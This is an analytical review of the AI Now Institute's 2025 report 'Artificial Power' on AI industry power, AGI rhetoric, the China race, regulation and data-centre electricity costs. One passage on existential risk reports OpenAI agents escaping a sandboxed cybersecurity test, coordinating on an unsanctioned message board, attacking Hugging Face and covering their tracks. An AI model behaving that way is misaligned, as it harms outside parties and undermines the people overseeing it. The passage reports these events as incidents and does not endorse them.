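# "Artificial Power": the AI Now Institute's 2025 report on the AI industry and the state

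## The report, its central claim and its evidence

*Artificial Power* (2025), by Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, is a report on the artificial intelligence (AI) industry and its influence over government, work and public services, mainly in the United States. The AI Now Institute, a US research and advocacy group that studies the power of technology companies, published it on 3 June 2025. Fifty-one people contributed material or comments, 47 of them from outside the institute. The contributors include staff of the union National Nurses United and of anti-monopoly groups such as the Open Markets Institute. They also include the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the institute and now runs the messaging service Signal.

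Kak and Myers West wrote the institute's earlier survey of the industry, *Confronting Tech Power*, in April 2023. They argued that AI concentrates power in the hands of a few large technology companies. *Artificial Power* keeps that claim and compares it with what happened over the next two years. In early 2023, newcomers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection seemed about to unsettle the market. By 2025, according to the report, the leading firms were Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which Microsoft, Amazon and Google backed.

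On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a federal cost-cutting team that Musk led. The next day he announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to build data centres across the country. "Artificial Power", finished that spring, does not claim to be neutral. It is written for people already campaigning against corporate concentration and what it calls tech oligarchy.

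### The argument

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model on which companies build many separate products. The models behind ChatGPT are the best-known example. Training one takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, and most developers rent the computing power from the cloud giants Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that could match or exceed people at most kinds of intellectual work, though it has no agreed exact definition.

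The argument starts with scale. Around 2012 it became clear that existing algorithms improved a great deal when researchers gave them more data and computing power. That favoured companies that already owned both, and Brennan and colleagues think it is no coincidence that those companies made "bigger is better" the ruling idea of the field. The same companies then win political support by promising AGI and warning of a race with China. With that support, AI spreads into hiring, housing, welfare and policing. Most people encounter it there when an employer, landlord or agency uses it on them, which is why "Artificial Power" describes AI as used "on us, not by us".

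These steps need different kinds of proof. The first is a claim about markets and the second is a claim about lobbying and public policy, and either could be true even if AI served the public well. Only the last depends on what happens when institutions use AI.

The title has a double meaning. The companies' power is real, because they have used AI both as a technology and as a marketing term to entrench themselves. It is also artificial in the sense of inflated. "Artificial Power" calls it contingent and "poised for disruption" because, in its view, the business rests on a bubble. The report acknowledges that these two claims are in tension. The combination is useful in a campaigning document because it gives readers a reason to oppose the companies and a reason to think they can succeed.

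"Artificial Power" has four chapters. Chapter 1 argues against the stories that make the industry's course look inevitable. Chapter 2 examines who profits from the AI market and who bears its losses, Chapter 3 collects cases of AI harming the public, and Chapter 4 sets out a programme for organisers and lawmakers.

### The record in Chapter 3

Chapter 3, "Consulting the Record", fills pages 46 to 67 and carries most of the weight of the claim that AI "consistently fails the public". The authors draw five conclusions:

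- Companies overstate AI's benefits and have proved few of them. One example is a 2021 review of 62 studies that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19 from chest scans. The reviewers found none of them fit for clinical use.
- AI products push aside people who know the field. A school district in Lockport, New York, spent a $4 million state grant on face recognition, and the president of its teachers' union said nobody had consulted the teachers.
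- Officials use AI to hide deeper economic problems and to make cuts under another name. DOGE, Michigan's benefit system and New York City's MyCity portal belong here.
- The gains go to companies and not to workers. A Senate investigation in 2024 found that Amazon's warehouse workers, whom software holds to quotas, were almost twice as likely to be injured as workers elsewhere in the industry.
- AI is often coercive. US immigration authorities repeatedly set a risk score so that it would not recommend release for anyone, and faced a lawsuit over it in 2020.

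"Artificial Power" draws on existing sources and includes no original survey, experiment or data. Its endnotes cite court cases, government audits, peer-reviewed studies, a lot of journalism, and research by advocacy groups, including the institute itself. Several contributors are also sources. Kevin De Liban of TechTonic Justice wrote the study behind the passage on AI and low-income people, and Stefanie Coyle and Rashida Richardson wrote the one behind the Lockport case. They know their cases well, but neither they nor the institute had much reason to look for counterexamples. The chapter also criticizes AI companies for relying on papers without peer review, though some of its own endnotes cite preprints.

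The report's broadest claim about performance is that peer-reviewed research shows AI failing in many cases "at even basic tasks". The executive summary makes much the same claim and cites one paper for it, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* by Raji and colleagues, which was published in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The individual cases are better supported, and three of them have a public record detailed enough to check.

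### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within days. According to the report, the medical-records company Epic released a tool in 2017 to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals began using it without testing it. Brennan and colleagues write that Epic advertised the tool as accurate 80 percent of the time, but researchers at the University of Michigan found it "accurate only 63 percent of the time".

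*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found a different result, an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan's academic health system, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen stay with sepsis than to a randomly chosen stay without it. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

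Accuracy is the share of all cases that a model classifies correctly at a given alarm threshold. At the threshold studied, the model raised alarms in 6,971 stays. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33 percent. The other 6,128 alarms were false, and the model correctly raised no alarm for 29,775 patients. Calculated from the published counts, its accuracy was about 80 percent. A model that never raised an alarm would have been 93 percent accurate without detecting any sepsis. Accuracy is close to worthless for a rare condition, which is why the researchers did not lead with it.

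The error probably began with the publicity. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the University of Michigan's press release on the study, says the model sorts patients correctly "just 63% of the time". That is a fair description of how well the model ranks patients, but it is easily mistaken for accuracy. Epic's own figure, 76 to 83 percent, was also an AUC, so the report mislabels both figures but compares the same measure, and the gap is real. The model's practical results are worse than the figure the report printed. It missed two thirds of the cases, and only 12 percent of its alarms were right, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.

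Epic disputed the study, as the report notes. TechTarget quoted a company spokesperson as saying that the model would probably have flagged 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, and that hospitals are supposed to tune it before use. Epic had counted sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician acted. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but he considers that definition of little use at the bedside. The misses also did less harm than one might assume from the raw number, since 60 percent of those patients got timely antibiotics anyway, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Still, the poor results were not unique to Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives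 a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the first model, across a combined cohort of 922,754.

The report's account ends with Epic overhauling the model, and results for the new version came later. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and measured AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The new model beat the old one at every site, but most of its alarms were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, between 13 and 26 percent of alarms were correct. As of August 2025, more than 100 health organisations were still running the original model. This is perhaps the best support for the report's point about hospitals that buy software and do not check it.

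### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan spent $47 million on an automated system to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. According to the report, the system accused more than 60,000 residents, and 70 percent of its findings were incorrect.

Both numbers come from a state review of cases from October 2013 to August 2015, which the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency described in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Staff reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. Some people had more than one case, so the review covered 49,910 people. The agency reversed 43,928 of the findings, or 70 percent, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

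The difference between fully automated findings and those a person had reviewed matters more than the average. The agency reversed 85 percent of the findings the computer had made alone, compared with 44 percent of those an investigator had also reviewed. Human review roughly halved the error rate but still left it unacceptably high.

"Incorrect" here refers to the accusation of fraud. According to the agency, residents in most of the reversed cases had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone. The false accusations still harmed people who faced fraud penalties, and the state ended up refunding $20.8 million.

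The main cause was a simple rule that spread a worker's wages evenly over a whole quarter. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in May 2017, partway through the review, that this rule accounted for 72 percent of the reversals so far. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of its thirteen weeks, including weeks on benefits. A clerk could have made the same mistake by hand, but automation repeated it faster and in more cases, with nobody there to notice. The US Department of Labor disallowed the practice, and the agency had stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015.

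### MyCity and DOGE

Of the three systems, only the MyCity chatbot belongs to the current generation of AI. New York City launched it in autumn 2023, on Microsoft's cloud platform, to explain city rules to business owners. Reporters from two newsrooms tested it the following year. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that it told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, told landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, said shops could refuse cash, which city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) describes a recording of a panel where Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, had discussed an airline chatbot that misinformed a customer. "That can't happen to government," he said.

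The city kept the chatbot running, added disclaimers and narrowed the questions it would answer. When the report went to press, the city's technology chief hoped to expand it. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, and by 4 February the city had taken it down. Mamdani's spokesperson said the decision originated with a member of the transition team who had read the newspaper coverage. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the city government had begun to adopt AI elsewhere.

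The chatbot was a small part of MyCity, a portal for city services that, according to the report, cost over $100 million. An audit by the New York City Comptroller (2026) also found $100 million in spending, along with a request for $81 million more, and concluded that the city managed the project poorly and supervised its contractors badly. Brennan and colleagues go further and suggest that serving residents may never have been the purpose. Their evidence includes Microsoft's refusal to disclose the chatbot's training data and an official who told the city council that the vendor should judge whether the tool worked. These facts are troubling, but bad management explains them at least as well as a hidden aim does.

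The chapter's pages on DOGE are weak in a different way, because they cannot serve as evidence about how AI performs. DOGE officials said AI could find budget cuts, detect fraud and judge which jobs were essential. "Artificial Power" argues that this talk gave cover for mass dismissals and for access to tax and benefit records, and that it is "beside the point" whether DOGE actually used AI or whether AI could do such work. That may be right as political analysis, but it leaves open whether AI played any part in the results. The long telephone waits reported at the Social Security Administration followed a 12 percent staff cut, which would lengthen waits with or without software.

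### What a list of failures can show

A collection of failures can refute the claim that AI reliably improves services, and it can show how the damage happens: an agency trusts a vendor's figure, nobody checks the output, and the people affected have no practical way to object. It cannot show how often this happens, which would require sampling systems without knowing how they turned out and comparing each with whatever it replaced. Michigan is a partial example of why the comparison matters. Separately from the fraud review, judges who heard appeals in the year to September 2016 changed or reversed 41 percent of the unemployment agency's decisions.

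*Artificial Power* points out that these cases came to light only because the victims worked out what had happened and went to court, so many more must remain hidden. That seems likely, but court cases also leave out the successes, because people don't sue when their benefits arrive on time.

The cases also raise the question of what kind of technology they are evidence about. Epic's first model was a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and Michigan's problem was largely a rule about averaging wages. "Artificial Power" argues that the techniques vary while the incentives and the ways of failing stay the same. This is persuasive as a point about institutions, and the three cases support it. It gives much less support to the chapter's claim that AI tools "have not improved in their capabilities" and that foundation models make matters worse. Epic's second model is a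 clear counterexample, and an old fraud detector is a poor guide to how a language model will perform.

Brennan and colleagues concede that AI is useful in medicine. They call it "indisputable" that AI could meaningfully help cancer research, and they credit it with advances in cancer screening and diagnosis and in drug repurposing, the search for existing medicines that could treat rare diseases. But they dispute that such work requires the unrestrained growth of the cloud giants. They add that the successful tools are not chatbots or large language models, and so are little evidence for the technology that the industry is now selling. That distinction is fair, but it also applies to Epic's model and Michigan's wage rule, which they count against AI in the same chapter although neither was a language model.

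## The arguments that won the AI industry state support

In Chapter 1, "AI's False Gods", Brennan and colleagues write that governments kept helping AI companies because of three arguments: AGI is close, the United States must beat China to it, and regulation would get in the way. Politicians in both parties have repeated all three.

### AGI as "the argument to end all arguments"

The term AGI dates from 1997, when researchers used it to distinguish machines with broad abilities from expert systems, which followed hand-written rules in one narrow field. OpenAI and other companies revived it in the 2010s, first to name AI that would rival and then surpass people, and later for marketing. Brennan and colleagues call it "the argument to end all arguments" because such a vague and enormous goal takes priority over everything else. Its promoters also don't have to show how it would work, as people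 who sold technical fixes in the past did.

Their clearest example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed concerns about AI's harm to the climate by saying that people aren't set up to solve climate change anyway. By this reasoning, if AGI has the best chance of solving it, we should respond to data centres' emissions by building more data centres. Brennan and colleagues reply that solving climate change also takes political will, international cooperation and help for people who lose their homes, and that waiting for a technical solution obscures these needs.

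*The Myth of AGI*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Brennan and colleagues argue that this exposes the commercial logic behind the lofty talk about AGI. That is a little unfair, because Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's newest technology once OpenAI reached AGI, so the contract needed a threshold both sides could measure. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.

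According to Brennan and colleagues, the Biden and Trump administrations both responded to the promise of AGI with investment, executive orders and a reluctance to regulate. The promise also gives officials an excuse to leave today's systems alone, since everything is supposedly about to change. It mainly benefits the companies with the most data and computing power, because investors have a reason to fund more of both if that leads to AGI.

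"Artificial Power" cites as a precedent the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent $1 billion, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The report describes the initiative as "universally acknowledged as a failure". The programme fell well short of the machine intelligence it had promised, but that description goes too far, since it also paid for early research on self-driving vehicles. It is a good parallel for the politics, because a foreign rival and a promise of general AI led the government to spend public money then too, but it has become a poor guide to the technology.

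### What the models can do

Brennan and colleagues claim that today's models are shallow and that AGI is speculation. They separately claim that talk of AGI helps AI companies, whatever their models can do.

The main evidence about the technology in *Artificial Power* is a survey in the report of a presidential panel at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. *Artificial Power* correctly cites the finding in AAAI (2025) that 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* gives the number of respondents as 475, of whom 67 percent were academics and 19 percent worked in companies. The question covered only one route to AGI, not how capable the models were or how soon AGI might come by some other route. The chapter's argument gets better support from another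 result, that 77 percent put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI.

Developers have since relied heavily on training models to reason step by step, so recent progress does not show whether scale alone would have been enough. But it is strong evidence against the description "shallow". Brennan and colleagues dismissed Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many disciplines, as "grandiosely named". Phan and colleagues (January 2025), who built the test, reported a best score of 8 percent. Anthropic (November 2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools.

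*Artificial Power* objected that a good exam score is a poor stand-in for curing cancer, and it still is. But that objection does not apply to open problems in mathematics, which have no answer key. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is to solve. The proof came with computer-checked code, and researchers posted simpler versions within days, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved in November, also with AI. These results are hard to reconcile with the chapter's view, borrowed from the linguist Emily Bender and the political scientist Henry Farrell, that large models can only remix what people have already made.

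The evaluator METR uses a measure closer to ordinary work, the "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human labour, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. These are largely software tasks with checkable answers. Deciding whether an unemployed person in Michigan meant to commit fraud is a different kind of task, and a model with a long time horizon may not do it fairly.

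These developments make "mythology" a much worse description than it was in June 2025, though they don't show that AGI has arrived, which would be hard to show without an agreed definition. They also don't affect the claim about interests, since a company can raise money on an accurate forecast as easily as on a false one.

### The race with China

In 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon used it to argue against regulation and for public money. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, that limits on technology such as face recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. It also repeats a *New Yorker* account in which OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that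 China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch.

Brennan and colleagues name three proposals that opponents attacked with the same argument about China: a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust bills aimed at technology companies, and an AI accountability bill. Congress passed none of them. The companies also had many lobbyists and many other arguments, so it's hard to know how much the China argument mattered.

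At that stage the companies mostly wanted the government to leave them alone. The later stage, which Brennan and colleagues call "AI arms race 2.0", adds active government help through subsidies, public investment, and export controls that keep advanced chips from China. They trace much of it to Biden, whose administration restricted chip exports and made it easier to build data centres. Trump dropped the conditions Biden had attached and made "global AI dominance" official policy. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for faster government purchasing of AI and fewer state-level rules. Sarah Myers West said it was "written by and for tech billionaires" (AI Magazine, 2025).

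Military suppliers have done particularly well. According to Transformer, the Pentagon requested roughly $800 million for AI in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024. While their chief executives were warning about China, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the Action Plan, including to justify looser copyright rules for training data.

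Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia is the exception. Chip controls closed off a huge market and left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy", so "Artificial Power" calls the arms race a "double-edged sword" for some companies. Nvidia has turned to promoting "sovereign AI", in which each country builds its own systems, and hopes they will use its chips. Anthropic, meanwhile, has lobbied for tighter controls. Chip controls are therefore weak evidence that the state does what "the industry" wants, because AI companies disagree about them and the government at times chose a policy that cost one of the country's most valuable companies a great deal of money.

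There is also some doubt about whether China is racing to build AGI. According to Transformer, China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. However, several heads of Chinese AI companies say they are pursuing AGI, and a public plan isn't a full account of what a government intends. Still, Transformer's agreement with much of what AI Now says about China is notable because the outlet's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is a foundation that also pays for a lot of work on catastrophic risks from AI.

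### Regulation as the enemy of innovation

In May 2023 Altman told Congress that regulating AI was "essential". Fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for severe dangers before release. The company said such rules should come from the federal government. Brennan and colleagues see the change as proof that the industry supported regulation only when none was imminent.

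The campaign against California's SB 1047 used the China argument. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the danger to California's "innovation economy". Anthropic opposed the bill at first and later gave it lukewarm support, writing that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

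Brennan and colleagues attribute Newsom's veto of SB 1047 to "immense pressure". Newsom's stated reason was that a law covering only the largest models could create a false sense of security. The companies had won that fight, but a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that still requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Europe moved toward lighter regulation of AI. The European Commission dropped its planned AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, and a group of large companies pledged €150 billion while asking for a "drastically simplified" set of rules. More than 40 major European businesses have asked for delays to the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, according to AI Magazine. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some of the Act's central requirements.

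Brennan and colleagues answer that good regulation helps innovation by giving newcomers a fair chance. Their example is the chip designer ARM, which prospered as an independent company after regulators opposed its sale to Nvidia. This is a decent argument for merger control, but it has little bearing on whether safety testing or liability rules slow companies down.

### The dispute over existential risk

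Existential risk from advanced AI is the danger that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Brennan and colleagues argue that people who warn about this risk help the industry, intentionally or not. In their account, the warnings make flawed products look all-powerful and feed the arms race with China. In 2023, they say, the warnings also drew attention away from harms that existing laws covered. Much of the resulting safety work was voluntary, and companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI helped government institutes write the standards.

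AI safety writers do not appear to have published a substantial reply to the report, but they have answered the same charges elsewhere, with mixed success.

The charge about the arms race has the strongest support. Transformer traces Biden's chip controls partly to officials and think tanks worried about AGI. One of those officials, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spent years warning about what AI might do, and in 2024 he proposed that a group of allied countries try to win the race by building up AI quickly and denying chips to their rivals.

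There is much less evidence that warnings work as advertising. Brennan and colleagues write that those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. The web version of the chapter, AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, supports this with a 2023 interview with Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton fits the description because he helped invent the technology and then left Google to warn about it, but it was his research that sped up the industry. The chapter cites no source for its further claim that the warnings lead more people to adopt AI.

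Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that experts with no stake in the companies are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by leaving OpenAI without promising to keep quiet. This is strong evidence against the claim that the fear is a marketing trick, but it is a weaker answer to Brennan and colleagues, who object mainly to the warnings' effects, because a sincere warning can still help sell a product.

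In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophe stories raised participants' ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants still thought were more likely than a catastrophe.

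In one contrary result, from the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe stories rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. So the public can apparently worry about catastrophe and present harms at once. But the report is mostly concerned with the agenda of legislators, who have limited time and may be different.

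In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give campaigners a practical reason to talk about present harms. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement and that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health.

SB 1047 fits poorly with the idea that existential-risk advocates keep regulation weak. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 statement on extinction risk. Another was an affiliate of the Economic Security Project, two of whose staff contributed to "Artificial Power". The two camps worked together for a binding law, and much of the industry fought them.

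Events in 2026 have made it harder to treat loss of control as only hypothetical. In July, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Wright (2026), in *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*, reports a UN scientific panel's conclusion that agents given a seemingly harmless task can set themselves dangerous goals and try to cover their tracks. The Hugging Face attack was far from an extinction event, but it hit a real company, and the agents were both flawed and dangerous, a combination the chapter hardly considers.

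The argument intensified in September. Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, repeated the older charge that this talk is a distraction, pointing to data centres and military AI. The left-wing magazine Current Affairs argued instead, in *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, that if AI could cause catastrophes, private companies should not control it. This position takes the risk seriously and is close to AI Now's own politics.

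AI Now's position in November 2026 was more measured than the report's talk of "fearmongering". According to the institute's *Press Archives*, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" in comments to *WIRED* on 10 November and recommended established methods of risk assessment. That leaves a narrower disagreement about what evidence should be enough to justify action when the feared event has never happened.

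### How far the state is an enabler

Brennan and colleagues describe the US government under both presidents as the industry's "chief enabler". Chen, who contributed to the report, mostly supports this view in *The Big AI State* (2026). Chen argues that the Trump administration is doing much more than deregulating, by reducing the risk of building data centres, opening foreign markets and buying stakes in important companies.

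Congress has given the industry less support than the White House has. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Supporters argued that America would otherwise lose to China, but on 1 July, four weeks after the report came out, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding.

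The government's treatment of Anthropic is harder to reconcile with its support for the AI industry. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one in September, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026).

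Brennan and colleagues partly anticipated this, writing that the administration would probably want companies to act "in ways that align more closely with state interest". "Patron" might describe the state's role better than "enabler", since a patron pays and expects obedience in return.

By late 2026 some of the industry's leaders were also asking for rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Altman had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Axios (December 2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture".

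Timnit Gebru, a contributor to the report and no ally of Sacks, had used almost the same words in October. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, an interview with Goodman (2026), Gebru argued that AI companies should face liability under existing laws and called their warnings "a ploy for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when companies control the rules meant to restrain them, often to shut out competitors. Amodei's plan could shut out a laboratory trying to catch up, though it would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training. The companies' behaviour over SB 1047 is a good reason to wait and see which of them still want binding rules when a specific bill comes to a vote.

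## Who pays for AI infrastructure and who carries the risk

The biggest technology companies spent more than $180 billion on data centres in 2024, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected to spend another $300 billion in 2025. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, the second chapter of the AI Now Institute's "Artificial Power" (2025), argues that these companies will keep most of the gains if AI pays off, while utilities, taxpayers and ordinary electricity customers will bear much of the loss if it doesn't.

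### Why cheaper computing might not hurt the cloud giants

Models cost money to run as well as to train. Each ChatGPT answer takes computing power, and much of the money spent on it goes to whoever owns the servers.

Microsoft's deal with OpenAI is the chapter's main example. In spring 2025 Microsoft was entitled to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue and to future profits of up to $92 billion. OpenAI paid Microsoft more than $1 billion a year for services, and developers building on OpenAI's models had to use Microsoft's cloud. Some of the money Microsoft invested in OpenAI came back to it, because OpenAI spent heavily on Microsoft's servers. The companies' October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft about 27 percent of OpenAI and committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

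In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest, trained with far less computing power, which seemed to threaten companies that had spent billions on servers. "Artificial Power" argues that the largest cloud companies benefit whether computing stays scarce or becomes cheap. They control the supply while it is scarce, and if it becomes cheap, their costs fall and people use more of it, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, likewise predicted that AI use would "skyrocket" as the technology became more efficient.

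The argument about cheap computing depends on how much more computing customers buy when the price falls. If the price halves, they must buy more than twice as much for revenue to rise. Cloud companies could also profit by keeping prices up while their own costs fall, but competition among them makes that harder.

The chapter notes that shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose on the day the DeepSeek news drove down shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, by nearly 17 percent. It doesn't mention that Microsoft fell about 2 percent and Google's parent, Alphabet, about 4 percent. One day's trading proves little, but two of the three largest cloud companies lost value on news that was supposed to benefit them.

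The report makes a better case that cloud customers are locked in. CoreWeave, a newer cloud company, went public with heavy debts and depended almost entirely on big customers such as Microsoft, with which it was trying to compete. Deloitte, which sells software and advice to governments, has a partnership with Google's cloud, so Google's AI model is the easiest one for it to add. The institute considers the objection that a shop doesn't prop up a utility monopoly just by using electricity. It answers that moving a business to another cloud is difficult and that the providers work to keep it that way. This would give them an advantage even if good models became cheap and plentiful.

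### Paying for demand that may not arrive

The institute thinks forecasts of data centres' electricity use are inflated. Analysts expected data centres to add 80 gigawatts of demand nationwide over five years, roughly the capacity of California's power system. One Texas utility alone reported requests for 82 gigawatts. Developers often apply to several utilities for the same project, so the requests add up to far more than anyone will build.

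Utilities have their own reason to forecast high demand, because growth attracts investors. A power plant lasts for decades, but large customers' minimum contracts run for about two years on average. If a data centre closes or never opens, the utility's other ratepayers, both households and businesses, may have to pay for the plant.

The best evidence for this comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions, normally three years ahead, in which power plant owners commit to having capacity available when demand peaks, and customers pay for this through their bills. According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. The price in the latest auction was $325.

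PJM's independent market monitor estimates that charges from the last four auctions would have been $29.4 billion lower without data centres, or 46 percent of the $63.6 billion total, Utility Dive reports. For the December 2025 auction, the estimate was $6.5 billion, of which about $6.2 billion related to data centres that did not exist yet, according to Utility Dive. Customers will owe the money whether or not those centres open on time.

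In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to protect consumers from such price rises. Joseph Bowring, who heads the monitoring firm, said PJM's current rules made the pledge impossible to keep there.

The auction totals overstate what customers pay, because some utilities generate their own power or buy it under separate contracts, as PJM told Power Magazine. The monitor's estimate also depends on how scarce supply is. The same data centres would have cost other customers much less on a grid that could expand quickly. The latest auction brought in only 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity, which New Jersey's investigators blame partly on obstacles to building.

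National evidence points the other way. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) is a study for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, it found that prices fell after inflation in the states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024, and generally rose where demand shrank.

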